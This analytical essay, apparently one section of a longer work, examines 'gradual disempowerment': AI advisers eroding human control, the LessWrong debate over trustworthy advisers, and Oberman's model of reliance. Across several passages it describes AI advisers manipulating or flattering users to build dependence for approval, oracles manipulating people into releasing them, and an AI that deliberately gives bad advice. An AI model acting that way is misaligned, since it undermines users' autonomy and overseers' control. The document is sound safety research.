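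A rival adviser could spot what members overlook. In the United States, nonpartisan lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel draft and check bills, but in August 2026 they were struggling with AI-drafted ones. The office spends longer fixing these bills than it would spend writing them from scratch, according to a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials and summarised in The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* noted that the faults include wrong terms and incorrect citations. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) adds that Congress had been losing its capacity to make policy for decades before chatbots arrived.

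For the question of who governs, AI that drafts well would be a harder case than AI that drafts badly. While the drafts are sloppy, parliament still needs its lawyers. Once the drafts are better than the lawyers' own, a budget committee will reasonably ask why their office is still needed, and a parliament that closes it loses its independent source of objections.

The rival can also be an AI. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public in Estonia built an AI tool that checks bills for mistakes, and it flagged a flaw that let online casinos avoid about 2 million euros a month in tax. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check legislation. Such a checker helps to the extent that its blind spots differ from the drafter's. Suppose the drafting AI puts a harmful clause into 10 of the 1,000 bills. An independent checker that catches 80% of them would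 miss 2, while a second copy of the drafting AI might miss all 10 because it has the same blind spots.

Elections let voters remove members who pass bad laws, but the new members may turn to the same AI. The *Roundup* mentions that the Swedish prime minister drew criticism for asking ChatGPT for second opinions, and that British MPs use it to write speeches. If government and opposition consult the same product, a change of government changes less than it appears to. An opposition party could promise to bring back human drafters. Elections would fail entirely only if no serious party could make that promise, perhaps because no drafters were left to hire, or if voters could not connect what had gone wrong in their lives with the laws that caused it. AI that shapes public opinion could help obscure that connection, which is one way that problems in culture spread to the state.

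The remaining lever is the officials who have to apply the law. It fails completely if AI takes over the administration, but then AI is doing more than advising. Advice alone could still weaken it, because an official willing to refuse unlawful orders may ask an AI whether an order is lawful. The paper's third kind of advice, on what the law is, therefore matters more than it first seems to. Still, officials don't need a legal opinion to stall on an order they object to, such as evicting a family in January.

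Whether the four levers would fail together matters at least as much as how likely each is to fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of being useless in a given decade, the chance that all four would be useless would be about 6% (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). If the levers depended entirely on the same few AI systems, that chance could approach 50%. The fifth claim, that failures reinforce one another, is a reason to expect a figure nearer 50%. However, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper considers only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out resistance and conflict. In the advice-only parliament, the officials' lever is the most independent of the four because it depends on who does the work.

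### Measuring the loss

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to track human influence before it is lost. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of output, the amount AI spends without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates and how common and deep people's relationships with AI become. For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in law, policy and security, how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

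AI's measured share of corporate decisions depends on whether the measure counts formal or real authority. Suppose a company takes 200 major decisions in a year, AI recommends a course on all of them, and the board adopts 190 of the recommendations. AI made none of the decisions if we count signatures, but 95% if we count adopted recommendations. If the board studied 40 of the 190 closely enough that it could have rejected them, the other 150 decisions, or 75% of the total, were primarily the AI's. This last figure is the most useful, but it is the only one of the three that the company can't work out from its minutes.

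Later work has tried to make the cultural measures precise. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence on culture with four parts. The first, for production, is

π = 1 − Σ α × A

where A is AI's share of the time people spend on one kind of culture, α is the weight of that kind, and the weights add up to 1. If news has a weight of 0.6 and music 0.4, and AI produces 20% of the news and half the music that people consume, the index is 1 − (0.12 + 0.20) = 0.68. The other parts cover who selects what people see, how much of their social time they spend with other people, and how diverse AI's output is compared with human culture. The selection part counts choices made with "meaningful human oversight", so it inherits the problem of the company's board: somebody has to judge which approvals were meaningful. The diversity part has a different weakness. It reaches its maximum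 whenever AI's output is at least as varied as the human baseline, even if people have stopped producing anything.

Researchers have also looked for the loss in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs become distorted, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions stop reflecting their values. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* presents the results for 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude, and finds potential for severe disempowerment in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the kind of disempowerment. In one example, a user sends a partner a confrontational AI-drafted message unchanged, and may come to regret it.

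*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes this from deference, which it does not treat as a problem in itself, and describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive. The low rates are therefore less reassuring than they look. A parliament could pass a thousand good AI-drafted bills and lose its human drafters even if nobody was misled in any conversation.

### Why limits on AI are stopgaps

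The remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, keep AI out of certain domains or restrict the assets it may own. They also include progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for keeping people involved, and social norms against AI that is too autonomous or answers to nobody. Kulveit and colleagues think such limits could gain important time but regard them as stopgaps. Each limit means forgoing something valuable that AI could have provided. The more is forgone, the more a firm gains by evading the limit and the more a country gains by not imposing it.

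Suppose the law requires a bank employee to approve every large loan. One bank gives each approver 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 minutes for each. A rival that allows an hour per loan needs 25 times as many approvers. Both banks obey the law, but the slower one will lose business to the faster one unless it avoids enough bad loans to cover the extra wages. A regulator could set a minimum time per loan, but that would give foreign banks an advantage, which is why "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that limits of this kind need international coordination.

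Mandated oversight is also weak against AI advice, because it protects humans' formal right to decide, which the minister never lost. A law requiring her signature on every bill would not change who governs unless it also gave her time, staff and someone to challenge the AI's advice.

Some of the other proposals come closer to that. The paper suggests faster and more representative democratic procedures, requirements that AI output in fields such as law stay understandable to people, and better tools for forecasting a policy's effects. It also calls for research into keeping whole societies, not only single AI systems, in line with what people want. But the lay summary of *Position* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

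The most ambitious suggestion is to give people AI delegates that would represent their interests faithfully and act fast enough to keep up with other AI. A citizen with such a delegate could contest an AI-drafted bill the day it appeared, but she would also have another adviser whose work she couldn't easily check.

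## The dispute over whether trustworthy AI advisers would protect people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would each work for one citizen. In 2025 several readers of their paper argued that loyal AI would do more than reduce the problem. They wrote that at least some people would stay in control if people could get honest and competent AI advice. Much of the argument took place on the online forum LessWrong, where the critics included Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Tom Davidson, an AI researcher.

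Most of the dispute concerns a world with single-single alignment, where an AI system reliably does what its one user or owner wants. Neither side expects people to reject much of what such a system recommends. Greenblatt thinks someone with a capable and loyal AI would do even better by letting it make all the decisions. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, expects people to notice AI systems' biases but rely on the systems anyway, as they do with Wikipedia, because almost nobody will have a more trustworthy source. The two sides disagree about whom the AI would serve, and about whether people would act if it warned them they were losing control.

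### The critics' case

Greenblatt's comments add up to the following argument:

1. People with power will ask AI what a change to their company or government would do to that power, and how to keep it.
2. Only a plainly misaligned AI would fail to tell them, for instance by deliberately giving bad advice, or by not really trying and hiding the fact.
3. People will explicitly control nearly all organisations, as shareholders, board members or voters, so they can vote to change one that is going wrong.
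4. They will want to change it, because losing power is against their own interests.
5. So if developers achieve single-single alignment at little extra cost, some people will keep control of the future.

Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

The argument holds even if the AI only answers the questions people ask it. Suppose a company's board is considering letting an AI run the firm according to a broad mission statement, and one member asks whether the board could still remove the system in ten years. If the AI honestly answers no, most boards would not go ahead. Greenblatt expects people to be too savvy to have an AI run an organisation for the sake of its mission when it could serve the people who control the organisation now. He finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would not ask for advice until the organisations they run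 had deluded them.

Greenblatt's conclusion covers only some people. He worries that a small group could use AI to seize power, partly by denying everyone else access to AI advisers or by manipulating what those advisers say. He also thinks more than half of humanity could plausibly die in conflicts during the transition, even if AI does what its owners want. He told another commenter that the typical person should not find his position reassuring.

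Greenblatt concedes that advice may not solve problems that require many people to coordinate, and that in principle everyone could seek power in ways that left all of them with almost none. But he sees no very plausible way for that to happen, and he doesn't think the paper describes one.

### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

Davidson questions whether people should mind losing these decisions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that well-aligned AI could handle many problems better and so increase people's effective control of their situation. He says refusing to hand over control to such AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues worry about politicians consulting AI on legislation, but this seems fine to Davidson if the AI is well aligned.

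This fits the condition that advice does no harm if it matches what people would have chosen with the adviser's understanding. It is harder to reconcile with keeping the ability to override, because a government that hands over its decisions based on good evidence, and later finds that the evidence was wrong, needs some way to take them back.

Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. Perhaps dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies. Davidson questions why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost power if truthful assistants told them they were heading for catastrophe.

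He grants that all humans could lose power even after developers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. His guess does not cover ordinary citizens losing their influence to an elite, which he considers a real risk, or AI that is somewhat misaligned without seeking power, which he considers a separate possibility worth some consideration. He made the guess after a couple of days of reading and labelled his notes "very rough".

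Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Replying under Davidson's post, Kulveit wrote that the argument holds for AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that it would fail if "aligned" meant something like carrying out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Davidson replied that even under the weaker definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Another co-author objected that even if the argument relies on misalignment, that is a very weak condition, since no current system is properly aligned.

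### Whether people can afford to stay in charge

One defender of the paper doubts that AI would remain an adviser for long, because competition would create pressure not to wait for people to decide. The defender imagines two teams, each made up of people and AI, in a contest that only one survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicts that team A will survive, but that its people will no longer be in power.

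Greenblatt would have team B instead ask its AI to make the people in B as powerful as possible. The AI could then compete exactly as A's does, while deferring to those people about how to use what it gains. Keeping them alive would cost little, since feeding everyone on Earth takes about 1% of the world's output today. If the two teams started out equal, B would win almost half the time.

He also considers the case where B still has to solve alignment. Suppose B's head start over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months. B spends one month on safety, which has a 50% chance of working. B then finishes first only if its head start was more than a month, which happens in 2/6 of cases, and its people keep control in half of those. Their chance of keeping control is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it would be if alignment were already solved.

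Greenblatt thinks B bears this burden only once, because well-aligned AI can help align its successors. The defender expects the burden to recur, because checking that each new system is trustworthy will always be expensive and reckless competitors will skip it. If B bore the burden three times, and each time its chance fell to a third of what it was, the chance would drop from 1/2 to 1/54, or about 2%.

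In Greenblatt's version, the people in team B keep the right to say what the resources are for. He is content for AI to decide nearly everything else, without people approving individual decisions. A minister in that position would not read any bills, but she would need to be able to tell whether they were producing a country she wanted, and to have the AI change course if they weren't.

### The monarch's formal power

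The paper's defenders make three arguments against the critics:

1. People can keep formal power long after it has stopped being real, as the British monarch has.
2. AI inside an institution will serve the institution, and the person nominally in charge will rubber-stamp what it recommends.
3. Leaders who understand the danger may accept it anyway, because giving up control later brings them an advantage now.

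Kulveit used the example of the British monarchy in his reply to Davidson, who had assumed that people with formal power over the state would keep their power. Much of British government happens in the King's name. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the proceeds, but in practice the present King can do neither. By convention he also approves every bill that Parliament passes, so his position is even weaker than that of the minister who has not refused a bill in four years.

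One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted tighter limits. Unpopular taxes in America led to a violent revolution, and then the French executed Louis XVI. The commenter argued that British kings peacefully gave up most of their remaining power only after these events. The equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in a few countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is much closer to the familiar picture of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

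The same commenter saw a smaller role for persuasion. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them came to sincerely believe that they should share power. But the court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire's opinions partly because few writers on its own side were as witty. AI could make such talent plentiful, so a campaign to keep people in charge might remain competitive even with 1% of the funding.

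Another commenter noted that medieval kings never had the power they formally claimed. They depended on wealthy landowners and nobles, who found the crown useful for settling disputes among themselves.

The monarchy therefore shows that a formal right can survive for centuries with little real power behind it, which is all Kulveit needed to answer Davidson's assumption. But the example is weak evidence that advice alone could remove the power behind a right, because Parliament had taxes and soldiers, and an AI that only gives advice has neither.

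### Whom the adviser would serve

Kulveit pressed Davidson on whom a government's AI would be aligned to. Kulveit argued that if it serves the state in general, no human has real power over it, and officials will approve its output without scrutiny. If it serves one person, such as the American president, the country has moved from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

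The dilemma is awkward for the critics because they also fear human coups. The natural safeguard against a president who uses the government's AI to seize power is an AI that obeys the law and the institution before it obeys her. Greenblatt anticipated this reply but doubted that such safeguards would lead to disempowerment, because people would ask AI about them too.

Davidson asked why leaders would not notice that the AI was working against them and adjust its goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. The paper's defenders answer that leaders already serve the institutions they head. On this view, a prime minister pursues some goals of her own, avoids egregiously harming citizens, and otherwise mostly does what keeps the state running and strong. In return she gets status and a share of the power.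 She would therefore have little reason to object to an AI that did the same.

When an AI adviser is honest, it can be hard to tell whether it serves an institution or the person who runs it. Suppose a finance minister asks whether AI should take over routine budget approvals. An AI that serves the ministry truthfully answers that this would halve delays. An AI that serves the minister adds that she would see 12 approvals a year, down from 300, and would soon lose track of where the money goes. If she asks the ministry's AI directly whether the change would weaken her, it should tell her so. That is all Greenblatt's argument requires, but it depends on her thinking to ask.

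Her AI adviser might also warn her but not help her. One defender of the paper imagines an AI politely telling its user that society is on a path to disempowerment and that only massive government reform would change this. The AI then says it cannot advise on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are monitoring it, and offers mental health advice instead. This defender also doubts that developers are even trying to build AI that serves individual people in Greenblatt's sense.

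Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that giving people their own AI advisers would help but would not be enough, because companies and states will have AI too. For the sake of argument, he divides the world's present agency into 60% for individuals, 20% for companies and 20% for states. Suppose AI doubles what individuals can do and multiplies what companies and states can do by five. The three parts become 120, 100 and 100, so individuals' share falls from 60% to 37.5% even though each person can do twice as much.

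That sum depends on the assumption that corporations would gain more, and Kulveit gives reasons for it. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but they are still people, and she may outsmart them. In future she might have only a cheap model against the most expensive one available. A company also has to divide its thinking among many employees, who misunderstand each other and cause delays, so it gains more than a person does from moving that thinking to AI. Even if the company's models were no better than hers, they could share information and work towards one goal, while the AI representatives of a million citizens would each pursue a different goal.

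Kulveit's group tried to test how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding, so the size of the weaker system's disadvantage is a guess. He prefers a political remedy, something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Greenblatt proposes making personal advisers more likely by having governments require AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models and the tools for adjusting them. A user who distrusted a developer's version could then choose one that a competing firm had aligned to her interests, without the security risks of releasing the model publicly.

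One reader asked what such an adviser could do for a manual worker who had lost his job to robots. It could explain his situation accurately, but he would have little to bargain with. The reader also expected governments and companies to take control of the scheme early, perhaps by insisting that every model put the law first and then rewriting the law.

### Whether people would act on a warning

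In their third argument, the paper's defenders suppose that leaders receive good advice and understand it. A co-author imagines a leader who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over and does as it pleases. As more leaders accept such terms, the others have to do the same or lose their positions in the meantime. Davidson replied that this still seemed to involve misalignment, since the leader could hand over to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author disagreed, because a leader may have to choose between power now and control later.

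Davidson also thinks a group this small could agree to stop. Its members would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes it easier to punish cheating, and AI could help them negotiate. Because the process is gradual, they could watch it happen and respond knowing more than anyone does today. The co-author answered that rivals who would all gain from an agreement can still fail to agree on how to split the gains, because there is often no obviously correct way to divide them.

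Steven Byrnes, another participant, doubted that people would use advice well even with no rival to fear. He argues that an AI that follows people's preferences will not create wisdom those people lack, an idea he calls the law of conservation of wisdom. His example is Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted any economist in the world and would have been told that price controls would harm Venezuela. Chávez either did not ask or did not listen, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect he would have treated an AI differently.

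Byrnes's other example is closer to ordinary administration. Early in the COVID pandemic, American officials blocked testing. An AI would have advised against making testing illegal if an official had asked, but Byrnes thinks nobody would have. He thinks junior officials would have asked what the standard procedure was, and senior ones which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An AI could have answered both questions truthfully and helpfully while testing remained illegal.

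This is a serious problem for the first step of Greenblatt's argument. Shareholders and presidents probably will ask AI advisers how to keep their power, because they care about it. But humans can also lose control through thousands of smaller decisions by people who are asking their advisers about something else.

Developers could build an AI that steered the official towards the better question. Byrnes considers that possible, but the wisdom would then come from the developers, who would have decided which of the official's preferences should count for more. An AI designed to change people in this way might protect them, but they would have less control over it than Greenblatt's argument assumes, and the developers might have only one chance to get it right.

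People may also prefer advisers that spare them bad news. Davidson tried to construct the strongest argument that disempowerment could happen even if alignment were solved. In his argument, companies are able to build truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. Eventually even the companies' own staff might have no truthful system to consult. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doesn't think the risk is large. AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, and he thinks that accuracy might carry over to other subjects.

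Another commenter pointed to climate change, where governments already have an authoritative adviser in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and still do less than its reports call for. One of the critics replied that the panel's reports are much less gloomy about the present course than this suggests. Either way, the main obstacle to climate action is that each country would like the others to bear the cost, and giving each country better advice doesn't change that.

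Duvenaud thinks the main unsettled question is whether problems that require collective action get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to make binding threats first, or the weaker states might refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would ruin them later.

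Duvenaud compares people's prospects to those of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city, some of whom have human representatives who sincerely take their side. The representatives see what is coming, but they can't make money as freely as people who have no monkeys to look after, so they slowly become a small, weak constituency. Companies and the government bid for the land or tax it, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud admits that the story is complicated. Its loyal advisers fail because others control the economy, so it is relevant to whether good advice can save people, but barely relevant to whether bad advice could disempower them.

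### When only some people listen

The critics also reply to Byrnes that humanity does not need everyone to be wise. This reply draws on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with equally capable aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, so they should keep roughly the share of influence they started with.

Christiano allows for people who put little effort into keeping their influence. Suppose unaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to gaining long-term influence, while people start with 99% and devote a tenth of theirs. The AI then ends up with 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of that influence. People keep the other 91%, and their share doesn't continue to shrink.

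A commenter extended this to people who ignore good advice. If only 1% of people listened to their AI advisers, human influence over the future might shrink to a hundredth of what it could have been. The commenter did not consider this a catastrophe, because those who listened would still hold their share and could help others to do the same. But many people would call a 99% loss disempowerment, and it would certainly be relative disempowerment in the paper's sense.

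Byrnes answered that some problems can't be divided into shares. If half the relevant leaders let their AI negotiate a treaty against reckless development, and the other half think doing so is stupid, the race continues. Davidson raises a similar problem with voting. People who seek the truth could invest wisely and protect their wealth, but if they are a small minority and a majority vote decides how to use the universe's resources, they would be outvoted and may lose nearly everything they cared about.

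Trustworthy advisers would also protect people only in proportion to what they own or control at the start. When Davidson suggested that AI could invest on people's behalf, a commenter answering for Kulveit pointed out that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, with or without an AI adviser. One of the critics replied that the same laws would hold back AI investors at least as much. That reasonably answers the fear that AI will outbid everybody, but most people would still fall behind the few who are allowed to invest.

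### Accepting AI advice by default

Philosophers have separately asked when a person should believe an AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts from preemptionism, the view that a reliable authority's verdict should completely replace a person's own reasons. To see the case for it, suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, an official does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 23% of questions (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80). The AI is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, so an official who always preferred her own answer would be wrong in 83% of them.

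Lange rejects preemptionism because it would leave people unable to notice the AI's remaining mistakes. He proposes that people accept the AI's output by default where it has proved reliable, and treat it as a weighty reason alongside their own. They should withhold or reconsider acceptance if the question is outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, if there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if they have reasons of their own that the AI plausibly did not consider. A person has to judge whether any of these conditions holds, so Lange concludes that people should keep the ability to override the AI even if all that matters is getting the right answer.

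On this account, a conscientious official could rationally accept nearly all of the AI's advice. As with the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, a high acceptance rate alone would not show whether she was still checking the advice.

The override also depends on things outside her control. If every ministry uses the same model and the human experts have retired, no comparably reliable source will disagree. Lange hopes looking for exceptions will keep experts in practice, but they would have to spot rare exceptions after long stretches in which the AI was right. He thinks few current systems meet his standard for default acceptance, and that narrow medical imaging tools come closest.

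Such tools can build up a record because doctors eventually learn which patients had cancer. Nobody can yet score an AI on whether people still control a government thirty years after reorganising it. Greenblatt expects powerful people to ask what will happen to their power. By Lange's test, that question therefore lies outside the area where any AI has proved reliable. They would need some other reason to trust the answer, such as good evidence about what the AI's developers had trained it to do.

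## A mathematical model of an adviser that can only talk

If nobody can yet check an AI's answers about who will hold power in thirty years, one precaution is to let it only answer questions. AI safety researchers call such a system an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, defines the term this way and examines the idea. An oracle can influence events only through its user, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes, and the user can always ignore the answer.

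Adam Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. The AI has no formal authority and carries nothing out, so any control it gains comes from advice. Oberman finds that a person who is free to ignore any answer can still lose control over the course of many answers, because the share they follow can grow.

### Earlier designs for a safe oracle

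Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom already thought that even an oracle would be hard to control. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) took the most pessimistic view, assuming that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle and that giving this answer would earn it the highest reward. They then proposed two designs that should be safe even under these assumptions.

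In one design, a computer occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everybody, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. But its answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, where publishing a prediction changed the result. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's errors fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. A government would also have to carry out whatever it asked about, since the computer can't score a prediction about a medical treatment unless somebody tries the treatment.

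The other design lets the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that its reward must depend only on its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together, which is the kind of series Oberman's model is about.

### Two equations

In each round of the model, the adviser sends a message and the person acts. With probability ε the person does what the message recommends, and with probability 1 − ε they do what they would have done anyway:

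what happens next = (1 − ε) × (result of the person's own choice) + ε × (result of following the message)

The equation mixes probabilities. If ε = 0.3, the person follows the message in 30% of rounds, whatever it recommends.

ε is therefore different from uptake. For an official who studies every recommendation and happens to agree with nearly all of them, ε may be close to 0. An experimenter could measure it by giving people deliberately bad advice.

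The second equation describes how reliance changes:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. A plain answer has η = 0, while a flattering or engaging message has a higher η. If ε is 0.2, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, ε rises by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, to 0.208. Growth slows as ε approaches 1 because less independence remains.

Oberman's example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone. Her goals have not changed, and she never decided to give anything up.

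### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can still guarantee, whatever the adviser says. To calculate it, he finds the value that remains when the person chooses the best plan they can and the adviser then sends the most damaging messages. This is a worst case, and he does not predict that advisers will be hostile.

His simplest example has two actions. Action A is hard and worth 1 per round, and action B is easy and worth 0. Without an adviser, a person always does A. If an adviser always recommends B, the person does A in only a fraction 1 − ε of the rounds, so the guarantee is 1 − ε per round, or 0.53 when ε = 0.47.

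The guarantee can never rise as ε rises, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. Suppose ε goes from 0.3 to 0.5. The adviser could send its old messages 60% of the time and otherwise recommend what the person was going to do anyway. The old messages would then take effect in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of rounds, as before. An adviser with more influence can therefore do everything it could do with less, so the worst case is at least as bad. This argument fails if the adviser's range of messages is too narrow, which isn't a problem for a chatbot that can write any text. For example, if an adviser can only say "do B" but gets approval when the person does A, more influence makes approval less likely.

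Oberman also limits how much a given level of reliance can cost. He adds up value over time with a discount factor, γ, which makes each round count γ times as much as the one before. If a person can earn at most 1 per round, the most they can earn in total is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 when γ = 0.95. The loss is at most

ε/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because following one bad message could ruin every later round, and the other because this could happen in any round. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.01/0.0025 = 4 out of 20. At ε = 0.05 the bound reaches the full 20, so it is uninformative from there up. In the two-action example, the loss at ε = 0.05 is only 1 out of 20, because a bad choice in one round does no harm in the next.

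The guarantee falls even if the adviser is kind. Suppose it always recommends A. The person does A every round and loses nothing, but at ε = 0.47 the guarantee is only 0.53, because they could not fully resist if the adviser changed. Oberman takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. Davidson, who thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a gain, would probably object to calling this a loss. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment partly reflects that view. It sums the harm already done and the fall in the guarantee, then subtracts a credit if the adviser actually helps. The index is zero for the kind adviser.

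### When building reliance pays

So far nothing in the model gives an adviser a reason to build reliance. Oberman supplies one by assuming that training rewards it for approval. The user's approval in each round depends on how good the message is, plus α × ε, because people who already rely on an adviser question it less and rate the same answer higher. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it loses c in approval now. But it raises ε by η(1 − ε) from the next round onwards. If reliance never fades, the later gain is

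αη(1 − ε) × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ)

Sending the message gives the adviser a net gain when this is more than c. For a user who starts at ε = 0, that means γ must be greater than c/(c + αη), where γ is the weight the adviser's training gives to approval in later rounds.

Oberman sets α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, which gives a patience threshold of 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser whose patience is below this threshold always gives plain answers.

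At γ = 0.95, γ/(1 − γ) is 19, so the adviser loses 0.1 and gains 0.19 by sending the first message that builds reliance. Later messages bring in less because less independence is left to convert. The gain, 0.19 × (1 − ε), falls to 0.1 at ε ≈ 0.47. Starting from ε = 0, this takes 64 messages (1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47). After that, the best policy is to give plain answers, and ε stays constant.

A company that watched only its ratings would probably be pleased, because approval eventually rises even though the answers end up no better than plain answers would have been at the start. If a plain answer earns an approval of 1 from a new user, approval drops to 0.9 at first, is back above 1 by the twelfth round, and eventually settles at about 1.47.

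More patience makes the outcome worse. At γ = 0.99, the adviser stops building reliance only at ε ≈ 0.90. If each message builds reliance ten times as fast (η = 0.1), the threshold drops to 0.5, and an adviser with γ = 0.9 keeps building reliance until ε reaches about 0.89.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that reliance doesn't fade. If it fades by 5% a round, about half is gone after 14 rounds of plain answers, and the first message yields only 0.097 at γ = 0.95, so it is no longer worth sending. If it fades by 10% a round, building reliance isn't worthwhile at any level of patience. Oberman also computed cases where reliance fades more slowly relative to its growth. In one, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the adviser builds reliance forever and ε settles at two thirds.

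### A check, a cap and a reset

Suppose a regulator checks an adviser before release and finds that users ignore it (ε = 0). The regulator also requires that no message change a user's behaviour by more than the current ε. Every message passes this test automatically, because somebody who follows advice in 10% of cases can't be moved by more than 10%. After 64 rounds ε is 0.47, and no message has failed. Oberman proves that the starting level of reliance alone can't give a limit on the eventual loss, other than the trivial one that people can't lose more than everything. The regulator would also need to know how far into the future outcomes count in the adviser's training.

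A cap holds ε below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversations. For example, a ministry could withhold the AI's recommendation in 99% of cases, chosen at random, to keep ε at or below 0.01. The general bound then permanently limits the fall in the guarantee to 4 out of 20. But below the cap, the adviser has as much reason to build reliance as before. At γ = 0.95, the cap also has to be under 5% for the general bound to give any guarantee, and few ministries would pay for advice that they withheld 95% of the time.

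A memory reset returns ε to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds, which removes the adviser's reason to build reliance if the session is short enough. In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round can benefit the adviser only in the 14 later rounds, for a total gain of 0.19 × (1 − 0.95^14) ≈ 0.097. That is less than the 0.1 the adviser gives up by sending it. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102, so the message is worth sending.

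The step from 15 rounds to 16 changes the best policy, but it hardly changes the outcome. In a 16-round session only the very first message is worth sending, and it raises ε to just 0.01. The same calculation for longer sessions gives the following results:

| Rounds before a reset | Reliance-building messages that pay | ε by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
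| 50 | 27 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.42 |
| No reset | 64 | 0.47 |

In practice, a company can reset what its chatbot remembers about a user, but the user still remembers the chatbot. Oberman allows for users who still trust the chatbot after a reset, and notes that its influence can then be large from the start of a session. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule about rewards may be more realistic. If training counts approval only within a short session, a message that builds reliance gets no reward for the approval it leads to in later sessions, even if the user's habit carries over.

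None of the three safeguards undoes what has already happened. Suppose a town can sell its reservoir but can never buy it back. The adviser tells the council to sell every week, and the council follows advice only 1% of the time. After 100 weeks, the chance that the council has sold is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, even though the cap has held throughout. Measured from the first week with γ = 0.95, the expected loss is only about 3.2 out of 20, because most of the risk is far enough ahead to be heavily discounted. For people who live in the town after the sale, the loss is the full 20.

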